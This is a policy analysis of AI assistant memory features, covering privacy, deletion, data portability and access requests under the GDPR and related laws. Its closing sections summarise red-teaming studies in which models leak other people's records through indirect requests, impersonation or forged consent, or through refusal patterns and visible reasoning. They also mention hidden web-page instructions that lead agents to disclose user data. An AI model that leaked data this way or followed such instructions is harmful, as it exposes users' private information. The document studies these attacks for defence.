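The most detailed evidence about the contents of a memory comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, which examined the archives of 80 donors to InVivoGPT. ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool called "bio", and each use left a record in the conversation file. The researchers searched for the tool's confirmation message, then traced back to the text ChatGPT had saved and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries in 1,058 conversations from 65 of the 80 donors.

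To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each entry, the researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "add to memory" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4 per cent, followed a message with such a phrase, and 25 people had made at least one such request. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent without being asked.

A keyword search can't establish that figure exactly. It would miss "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" unless "keep in mind" was one of the search terms. The researchers' example search terms are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The search could also count "how do I save money?", which contains a keyword but isn't a request to remember anything. Still, users could have prompted half of the entries only if the search missed more than 900 requests, so ChatGPT almost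 certainly wrote most of them unprompted.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and asked it to label the entries. It found personal data in 28 per cent of them and special-category data in 7 per cent. Among people who had any entries, 91 per cent had at least one with personal data, 54 per cent had one with special-category data, and 35 per cent had one about health. These percentages are rough, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time and with GPT-4o 74 per cent of the time.

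At the time, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively. Yet about 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were labelled sensitive. Even if all 84 entries that users had asked for were sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive ones without a detected request. Some of those 60 may be labelling errors, but probably not all of them are. OpenAI's current guidance acknowledges that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

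GPT-4o also checked the entries for psychological content, using seven categories from research on how people understand each other's minds. At least one category applied to 52 per cent of the entries, and the researchers' labels agreed with GPT-4o's 93 per cent of the time. Some of these entries were intimate, such as one about a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another about a user who found that marijuana helped them slow down. But 73 per cent of the psychological entries recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, so an entry counted in the 52 per cent did not necessarily reveal someone's fears or state of mind.

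### How accurate the entries were

The study reports that 84 per cent of the memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said. This figure is the average word overlap, meaning the share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's full history. The average fell to 47 per cent when entries were compared only with the message that triggered them. A history of thousands of words will contain most common words anyway. The histories used here also included ChatGPT's earlier memories, so if ChatGPT saved a mistake and later repeated it, the repetition would have counted as grounded.

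In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history and rated how well the history supported it. It rated 77 per cent of the entries as stated by the user, directly or in other words, and another 14 per cent as following logically from what the user had written. It rated 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of these low ratings were too low, because the information was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o did not have.

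Other low ratings reflect real guesses. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana, which is harmless and probably right. If a novelist asked about the early symptoms of HIV for a character, a similar guess would put a false and damaging statement in the profile. In the study, one user asked for a more interesting occupation for what seems to be a fictional character, and ChatGPT saved that somebody had become creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. In a list of memories, without the conversation to suggest that the person was invented, the entry looks like a fact about someone the user knows.

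The study covers a small group of paid volunteers who used ChatGPT heavily, nearly three quarters of them men. Its data come from the older design, in which ChatGPT wrote memory entries one at a time during conversations. No comparable figures exist for the summaries that ChatGPT now compiles in the background, or for Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT's newer summaries might hold more about each user, since they draw on many conversations and do not depend on strong cues.

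### What memory changes for an intruder

The 65 people had an average of about 32 entries each. The study's examples are mostly one sentence long, so an intruder could read 32 of them in a couple of minutes, while a full log would take hours.

The study does not give enough information to calculate how far ChatGPT condensed these logs. The 1,058 conversations that produced an entry contained 22,971 turns, or one entry for every 11 turns, but the researchers did not count turns in any other conversations. At InVivoGPT's minimum of 100 conversations each, the 80 donors had at least 8,000 between them, and at most 13 per cent of those produced an entry. The rate for whole logs must therefore be much lower than one entry for every 11 turns.

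For an intruder who already has the full log, the memory saves less work than this comparison suggests. The researchers used three openly available language models to imitate ChatGPT's memory, either showing the model ten examples or training it further on about 87 entries from five people. Two of the researchers judged around 80 per cent of the resulting memories highly similar to ChatGPT's own. The models took 0.13 to 0.39 seconds per message. Karnam and colleagues' donors averaged about 2,750 turns each, so at that speed a model could turn a log of average length into a profile in 6 to 18 minutes.

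That profile would also reveal more than ChatGPT's. When the models extracted a memory from every message, 32 to 35 per cent of those memories contained sensitive information, compared with 28 per cent of ChatGPT's original entries. The log still contained many sensitive details that ChatGPT had left out of its memory.

Memory adds most to a leak when the intruder does not have the full log, or when the memory contains something the log lacks. A suspicious partner with no technical skill and a few minutes alone with the phone may be unable to get the full log. The user may have deleted the original conversations, or an assistant connected to Gmail may have stored facts that the user never typed into a chat.

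### Asking the assistant

A partner holding the user's phone would not need an archive. OpenAI tells users that they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, and ChatGPT cannot identify who is asking. Asking takes seconds and avoids the wait and the download link that protect an export.

Google's *Make the switch* describes a prompt that people can paste into another assistant to get a summary of their preferences, relationships and personal context. Google offers the prompt to users who want to move to Gemini, but it would work equally well for anyone else with access to the account.

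An intruder might also learn about the user without asking about them. Suppose a woman has asked ChatGPT about moving out in June, and her husband later uses her account to plan a family holiday. ChatGPT might suggest July because of the move. OpenAI sometimes lists the sources of a personalised reply below it, and these can include the past chat.

An assistant's account of its memory would be less reliable than an archive. The assistant can leave things out or invent them, and neither the intruder nor the user can easily check. A user who wants to know what the company holds should therefore not rely on that account.

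A company could require a password or fingerprint to open the memory page, which would only slightly inconvenience most users. Protecting the conversation is harder. The assistant could ask for a fresh login when someone requested everything it knew about the user, but asking before every reply that used a memory would make the feature tiresome. Someone could still piece together the profile by asking ordinary questions about gifts, meals and travel.

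### Access and portability

The right of access almost certainly covers memories, including inferred ones, since it extends to a provider's inferences about the user. This includes wrong guesses, which users can't ask the company to correct unless they know about them.

By this standard, 28 per cent is too low an estimate of the share of entries containing personal data. Nearly all of the 2,050 entries would probably qualify. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat general facts that do not identify anyone, such as a language preference, as non-personal. But "User likes Nirvana" is personal data when OpenAI stores it under Maria's account, even though it identifies nobody on its own.

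Showing the user a memory summary may not satisfy Article 15, because a summary is not a copy and OpenAI's summary can omit details that OpenAI considers unsuitable. If OpenAI stores those details elsewhere as part of the user's memory, it should include them in its response to an access request. When an assistant only searches old chats and saves no new notes, the chats already contain most of the data the user could get.

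Data portability covers less, because it applies only to data the user has provided. That clearly includes "Remember that I'm vegetarian" but not a conclusion that ChatGPT drew from someone's taste in music. Paraphrases are harder to classify, since the user supplied the fact but the company's software chose the words. The right is meant to let people take their information to another service, which favours including paraphrases. Portability would then cover the 77 per cent of entries that quoted or paraphrased what users had said, and the remaining 23 per cent would be doubtful or excluded.

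The distinction would be awkward to apply because OpenAI would have to record how it arrived at each memory, and a background summary can mix a stated fact and an inference in one sentence. It would be simpler for OpenAI to hand over everything, which it has to do anyway for an access request.

### Whether exports include the memory

Anthropic says Claude's exports include all memory data. An intruder who downloads a Claude archive therefore gets the short profile along with the conversations.

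Anthropic says that an organisation's owners on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans cannot view or edit an employee's individual memories, but that administrators can export all memory. If an employee has turned on sensitive topics, an employer might be able to use an export to read memories that the settings page hides. Both memory and sensitive topics are off by default on Team plans, and an owner must allow them before an employee can turn them on.

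OpenAI does not mention memory in its description of ChatGPT's archive, but the 80 donated archives contained saved memories in the conversation file, among the records of ChatGPT's tools. A user could easily have overlooked them there, while a researcher or thief who knew the tool's name could find them all with one search. It is unclear whether the archive also includes the summary that ChatGPT now compiles in the background. If it does not, the user can still ask for it in an access request.

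Google's position is also unclear. It does not mention memory in its guide to the export tool for organisations, but it has a separate help page about viewing and managing a memory summary in Gemini.

Omitting the memory from an export reveals less to an impostor, but it also prevents the real user from checking the part of the record that the assistant uses. The omission protects little if the impostor can sign in and read the memory on screen.

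### Deleted chats and surviving memories

Saved memories often remain after a user deletes the conversation they came from, though the user may assume they are deleted too. Deleting a memory also usually leaves the conversation in place.

| Action | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a ChatGPT chat | The chat | A saved memory created from it |
| Deleting a saved memory in ChatGPT | The memory | The chat, and for up to 30 days a log of the deleted memory |
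| Choosing "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT | Most future references | The chat, file or email that the information came from |
| Turning off ChatGPT's use of chat history | Information remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
| Deleting a Claude chat | The chat | Memories created from it |
| Deleting a Gemini chat | The chat and its activity record | Information the user asked Gemini to save |

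OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which announced the saved memory feature, told users that deleting a chat does not erase the memories saved from it and that they must delete the memory itself. OpenAI now advises users who want to remove a fact completely to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared the fact, and any copies in the memory summary, files and connected apps.

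Under its old memory design, Claude removed deleted conversations from its summary within 24 hours. Under the new one, memories stay until the user deletes them separately. This suits people who clear out old chats and still want Claude to remember their job, but it is worse for someone who deletes a chat because it was dangerous to keep. Anthropic also says that memory follows its chat retention rules and that memories remain when a chat expires, two statements that seem to conflict.

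On Gemini, deleting a chat also deletes the related activity, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. But a March 2026 copy of Google's privacy answers, kept by ConductAtlas, says that saved information remains until the user deletes it. Gemini's automatic deletion after 18 months would therefore probably not remove it. Google's description of chat deletion does not explain what happens to details that Gemini has learned on its own from past chats.

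Similarly, when a user locks a ChatGPT conversation, messages sent while it is locked do not affect other chats, but ChatGPT keeps what it had already remembered from the conversation. A user who locks a chat about a divorce should therefore also check the memory.

Deleting a memory in the settings may also leave its exact wording in the conversation log, because the donated archives show that ChatGPT recorded each saved memory in the conversation file. The study did not test this, but it would be consistent with OpenAI's advice to delete both the memory and the conversation.

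These gaps matter for access requests because a provider must supply whatever it still holds. The archive could include a profile of a user who has deleted every chat, or the conversations behind a profile the user has deleted. Providers could fix much of this by offering, whenever a user deletes a chat, to delete the memories that came from it. They would have to record which chats each memory came from, which is easy for a note written during one conversation but harder for a summary of several hundred.

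### Rewriting questions before sending them

Attribution Shield, a tool proposed by researchers, warns users when a message could produce a sensitive memory and offers a less personal version. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a question about strategies for quitting. The user gets similar advice, and ChatGPT has less basis for recording that the user smokes cannabis.

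The study reports that over 94 per cent of the rewritten questions prevented attribution to the user. The test was small and fairly easy. To avoid replaying whole conversations, the researchers chose about 36 messages that had each produced a memory at the first mention of a subject. They showed GPT-4o each original with its rewritten version and asked which revealed less about the user's own actions. GPT-4o chose the rewritten version in 94.4 per cent of cases when the model with extra training had written it, and in every case when the model that had only seen examples had.

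Questions rewritten to reveal less can still reveal a good deal. Someone who finds several questions about quitting cannabis in Maria's log will suspect that she uses it, even if she phrased them impersonally. The researchers also did not test whether ChatGPT's memory feature would save anything from the rewritten questions.

Two of the researchers judged that the replies remained useful after the rewriting in 87 to 91 per cent of cases. The failures could be serious despite being few, because good medical or legal advice often depends on details that the tool removes, such as the user's age or other illnesses. The tool would be most useful for general questions, with the user free to ignore its suggestion.

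If the tool rewrites the message before it leaves the user's device, the personal version never enters the provider's log, so neither an impostor nor a misdelivery can expose it. If the provider rewrites the message on its own servers, it receives the original and may keep it. The models the researchers tested have 20 to 32 billion parameters, which is too large for most phones, but smaller models might work.

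### Separate, expiring and local memories

A simpler remedy is to save less. Claude's memory excludes sensitive topics by default, so someone who opens the memory page should find nothing about the user's health or religion if the filter works as intended. Anthropic has not published the filter's error rate. The ChatGPT study shows why one would be useful, since OpenAI also had a policy against saving such information unprompted.

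Keeping memories separate can limit accidental exposure. Each Claude project has its own memory, and ChatGPT offers a project-only setting that stops chats inside and outside the project from drawing on each other. A user could keep questions about an illness in one project, then share their screen at work while using a chat outside it, without a reply mentioning the illness. But someone with the account password can still open every project. To prevent this, the provider would have to lock each memory with its own passcode and leave locked memories out of ordinary exports.

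Memories could also expire. Once a trip is over, ChatGPT currently rewrites its note to say the trip is in the past, which keeps its answers accurate but also keeps the record that the user went. Deleting the note would be better for privacy. A company could let users choose how long memories last, perhaps three months for most things, with an exception for facts they want to keep, such as allergies. The chats would need the same limit, or the assistant might save the fact again from an old chat. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from remaining chats when a user turns memory off and later turns it back on.

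Storing the memory only on the user's device would protect best against impostors and misdelivery, because the provider could not release a profile it did not have. Unless the model also ran on the device, the device would still have to send the relevant parts to the provider whenever the assistant used them. Those parts could end up in the conversation log, so the provider would need to delete them after each reply. By contrast, Claude's Cowork tool, which carries out tasks for the user, currently has access to memory when it runs in Anthropic's cloud but not when it runs on the user's own computer.

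Local storage would not protect the memory from a partner who can unlock the phone, and a user who lost the phone would lose the memory unless they had a backup. A backup encrypted with a key that only the user holds would prevent that loss without giving the provider a readable copy. An access request to the company would then return less data, but the user would already have the memory.

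## Transfers between assistants and requests handled by software

A user who switches assistants can copy old conversations and memories to the new one. This does not delete the originals, so two companies then hold the same private record.

### How a history moves

Gemini accepts either a full archive or a short summary. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can download a ZIP file from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it to Gemini, which accepts up to five files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes. Google saves the imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. Users can later delete a single chat or everything imported from one file.

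Google's chat import tool is for adults with personal Google accounts. In April 2026, Google's instructions excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but Google offers the same tools to British users, according to its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026) reports that Meta also imports chat files.

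To move a summary, the user pastes a prompt into the old assistant and copies the reply into the new one. The prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* asks for every stored memory, including the user's name, location, job and family, in the user's own words where possible. Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate memories, though it may drop personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and tells users they can edit the prompt to leave out sensitive information. A Taiwanese guide, 蘇's *換AI不用重教一次！* (2026), covers moves between Claude and ChatGPT in both directions.

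In a direct transfer, the old company would send the data straight to the new one. Android Authority reports that Gemini has no such link to other assistants, so users have to export their data by hand. Some use an outside service instead. MemoryPlugin, a browser extension, copies all of a user's saved ChatGPT memories to its own service and makes them available in Claude and Gemini.

| Route | What moves | New copies |
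|---|---|---|
| Uploading an archive | Whole conversations | The ZIP file on the user's device and the chats at the new company |
| Pasting a summary | Memories and whatever else the old assistant reports | The reply in the old chat history and the memories at the new company |
| Using an outside service | Memories, conversations or both | The outside service's own copy |

If a user imports ChatGPT conversations into Gemini, a later Google Takeout archive would probably include them, because Takeout delivers the activity record. An intruder in the Google account could then get those conversations even if the user had closed the ChatGPT account. Closing that account may also leave the user unsure whether the data is gone. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026), which proposes a shared format for AI memory, complains that users have no way to prove a company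 has deleted their AI memory.

Import tools could also help a thief. Google's instructions mention no check that an archive belongs to the person uploading it, so someone might be able to load a stolen archive into their own Gemini account and ask questions about the victim.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a tool called Selective Memory that lets users choose what to move. It runs on the user's device, flags possibly sensitive conversations in a ChatGPT or Claude archive, and produces a new file without the parts the user removes. The tool flags conversations using simple keyword and pattern rules, so it would probably miss a secret described in ordinary words. Users must also install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one, which will deter most people. The full archive stays on the device unless the user deletes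 it, and Tech and Social Cohesion warns that such an archive could endanger someone stopped at a checkpoint in a conflict zone.

### What the law requires of the sender

Under Article 20 of the GDPR, users can have their data sent directly from one company to another where this is technically feasible. Few companies make such transfers. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a nonprofit that builds transfer tools and works with Google and Meta, argues in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) that technical difficulty is no longer a plausible excuse.

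Users may also send more than Article 20 covers. Leschke, Pöhn and Pallas (2024) observe in *How to Drill Into Silos* that some request forms do not let people choose between access and portability. If one download serves both rights, users who only want to switch assistants may also pass on the old company's inferences about them.

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets a stricter rule for companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Article 6(9) requires them to give users, and third parties the users authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to the users' data. The duty covers only the services listed in each designation. The Commission can list virtual assistants, and it has made it a priority to monitor whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, according to DTI's *Our regular regulatory roundup* (2026). In August 2026, it designated ChatGPT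 as a very large search engine, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Digital Services Act is a separate law and does not require data portability.

California's Digital Choice Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would explicitly cover AI companies. According to a summary by BillTrack50 (2026), users could request copies of what they told an AI model, their interactions with it and the data generated from those interactions, except for trade secrets. Virginia has a similar proposal.

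Under the GDPR, a recipient is responsible for its own processing, so it is normally liable if it handles the data carelessly. The sender did not choose the recipient and is generally not liable for what happens after the transfer, but it must verify the user's request and deliver the data securely to the right company. A platform can also be at fault for giving outside apps access without proper checks. In 2018, the UK regulator fined Facebook £500,000, partly for failing to suitably check the apps on its platform. One of those apps had collected data that reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

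Fraud is harder to remedy. If a fake backup service persuades Maria to upload her ChatGPT archive, OpenAI may have done nothing wrong, and the people who ran the service may be impossible to find.

### Easy transfers and trustworthy recipients

Easy transfers give users a real choice between assistants. Someone who learns that another chatbot is safer may stay with their current one because it has information about their work, family and habits. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) argues that companies increasingly gain a lasting advantage from understanding individuals over time, and that this could lock personal context inside a few companies' systems. If users could leave easily, those companies would have to compete on quality.

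Making it easy to transfer a conversation history between assistants also makes it easy to send the complete history to a company that will misuse it. DTI's *AI & Data Portability* therefore proposes that users be able to download their data or have it sent directly to another company. In a direct transfer, each company would vet the other's privacy, security and authentication practices.

Separate vetting by every platform is expensive. If four platforms each reviewed the same ten apps, they would carry out 40 reviews and ask many of the same questions each time. DTI's *Talking about Trust* (2025) proposes that each app register once instead, and that all the platforms rely on the result. DTI's Data Trust Registry checks authentication of the parties, jurisdiction, data security, transparency and the user's authorisation (DTI, 2025).

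The registry finished its pilot in April 2026 with more than ten companies listed. Meta uses the registry's results when deciding which companies may connect to its transfer tools, according to DTI (2026). Listed companies can also display a badge, which DTI introduced in June after companies asked for a more visible sign of trust (DTI, 2026).

Vetting can hinder competition because the platforms that decide whether to trust a newcomer may also be its rivals. DTI depends on cooperation from some of the largest platforms. A shared standard at least makes it harder for a platform to invent its own reasons for delay. A more practical weakness is that the registry covers direct transfers, while users mostly move AI histories by uploading files themselves. A badge may help users choose where to upload a file, but they can still choose a service without one.

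If vetted transfers are slow, people will use riskier methods. DTI says that users already give OpenClaw, an AI agent, their local files and the credentials for their online accounts, which it calls "a wildly insecure path". A quick direct transfer to a vetted company would be safer, and would avoid leaving a ZIP file on a shared computer. The transfer would need the same safeguards as an export, since a hijacker could otherwise send the victim's history to their own account at a vetted company.

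### Agents who make requests for users

Users can also authorise a lawyer, a relative or a company to make an access request for them. The provider must then verify the user's identity and check that they authorised the agent. In California, it may ask the agent for the user's signed permission. It may also ask the user directly to prove their identity or confirm the permission, which guards against forged letters of authority.

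Sending the archive to the user instead of the agent would prevent many leaks. A false agent would gain nothing from a request if the archive arrived in the real user's account, and a user who had really hired an agent could still forward the archive. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on access, a provider that considers an agent's portal insecure need not send data there and can use its own secure procedure. Receiving and forwarding the archive takes more effort from the user, who may have hired the agent to avoid that work.

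A new California law, SB 923, may make such checks easier. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it requires businesses that operate only online and deal directly with consumers to offer an online method for privacy requests, such as a web form or portal, and not just an email address. A portal can require a login, though the law does not mandate one.

An AI agent working in the user's browser may already be signed in to ChatGPT, so it could request an export without proving that it has authority to act on the user's behalf. To OpenAI, the request could look the same as one the user made. The UK regulator accepts requests written with AI, but a well-worded request from a valid session doesn't show that the user wanted the agent to make it. Attackers may also be able to manipulate the user's own agent. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025)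 cites earlier research on web pages with hidden instructions that prompt agents to disclose their users' data.

Providers could let agents request an archive but not download it. The user would confirm the download on another device. This would stop an agent that had misunderstood its task or was under an attacker's control, provided the agent could not also operate the second device.

A company that collects archives for many people creates a further risk. If it had 10,000 customers with as many conversations each as the average InVivoGPT donor, it would hold about 4.6 million conversations. An intruder could take them without deceiving OpenAI, Google or any of the customers. If the company also held records from banks and shops, the intruder could combine them without sending the chain of requests that the attackers in *From Shield to Sword* needed.

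Such a company can reduce the danger by processing archives on the customer's device or deleting them after delivery. A service meant to give several assistants a lasting memory can't delete everything, so it should at least encrypt each customer's data separately. The UK government is consulting on a voluntary authorisation scheme for data intermediaries, which may include a public register and trust mark. The EU's Digital Omnibus would instead remove compulsory reporting and labelling for such services.

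### Assistants that answer requests

A provider might also use an AI assistant to answer access requests. The assistant could explain the procedure, find the user's records and send them. But if it can see several people's records, it has to decide which ones the person in the conversation is allowed to receive.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested whether models can do this reliably. Each of 12 openly available models received three invented records, one belonging to the logged-in user and two to other people, along with a written rule to give personal data only to the person it concerned. The 90 test scenarios were set in places such as a hospital portal and a tax office, with requests in six languages. In each scenario, an ordinary user who knew another person's name wrote a request of a sentence or two.

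Most models usually refused a direct request for the other person's social security number and diagnosis. They refused less often when the request asked them to correct a mistake in the record. The larger version of Apertus, a Swiss model, leaked data in 4 per cent of direct requests and 95 per cent of these indirect ones. A stricter rule lowered the second figure only to 88 per cent. The larger Gemma 4 model leaked nothing in either test, but it still answered questions about which of two people was older, and was right 96 per cent of the time.

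Some models leaked information through their refusals. When asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, one model refused for 75 per cent of people who had one and 25 per cent of those who did not. Models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes included private data in the reasoning but not in the answer. This happened in 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies, depending on the model, and it matters if the provider displays or stores the reasoning.

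The study also tested how models handle requests from authorised representatives. Qwen3 8B, a small model, released data in 91 per cent of cases in which the user claimed to be a representative but was logged in as somebody else. Both Gemma 4 models and the larger Olmo model did so in at most 6 per cent of cases when they reasoned first, while serving 81 to 100 per cent of genuine representatives. Even 6 per cent would be too high for a company that handles thousands of requests, since an impostor can try again.

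Zhang and Yang studied longer exchanges, in which one AI agent guarded a person's data and another tried to get it. They invented 100 situations and ran each ten times with imitations of services such as Gmail and Facebook. When GPT-4.1 mini was the attacker, GPT-4.1 leaked some of the data in 19.2 per cent of runs, and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano did so in 42.4 per cent.

The researchers then had a model improve the attacker's and the guard's instructions in turn. Their score was 100 per cent if everything leaked in the guard's first action and zero if nothing leaked. With GPT-4.1 mini as both attacker and guard, improved attacks raised the score from 3.4 to 76 per cent. These attacks came to include impersonation and forged consent. Better defensive instructions cut the score to 2.5 per cent, new attacks raised it to 42.2 per cent, and a second round of defence cut it to 7.1 per cent. The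 final defence relied on strict identity checks in a fixed order. With GPT-4.1 as the guard, the same defence reduced the score to zero.

Neither study shows how often a real provider's assistant would leak. The people and records were invented, and the models were smaller or older than the best available in December 2026, which may well resist these requests better. Written instructions were the only protection in both studies, whereas a well-designed service would have others.

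### Enforcing access outside the model

A model cannot reveal a record it never receives. Suppose a provider's assistant can call a function that fetches a conversation log. If the model fills in the account number, a persuasive stranger might get it to enter Maria's. If the provider's server takes the number from the login session instead, the function can return only the signed-in account's log, whatever the stranger says.

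The server should apply the same rule to searches, stored reasoning and anything else the model can read. It should also make the final decision to release an archive, after a fresh login or a confirmation from the user. The model can still explain the process and help the user understand the files.

The provider's access system needs to record whose data each representative may receive, which data the permission covers and when it ends. The server can then enforce those limits before passing any data to the model. In Otroshi Shahreza's test, the larger Qwen3 model gave diagnoses to 59 per cent of representatives whose permission excluded health data. A server that withheld the diagnosis field would have prevented those disclosures without relying on the model to interpret the permission.

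These controls cannot detect a thief who has signed in as the user. If a genuine user has lost access to the account, the assistant should send them to a separate recovery process and should not be able to waive the login.
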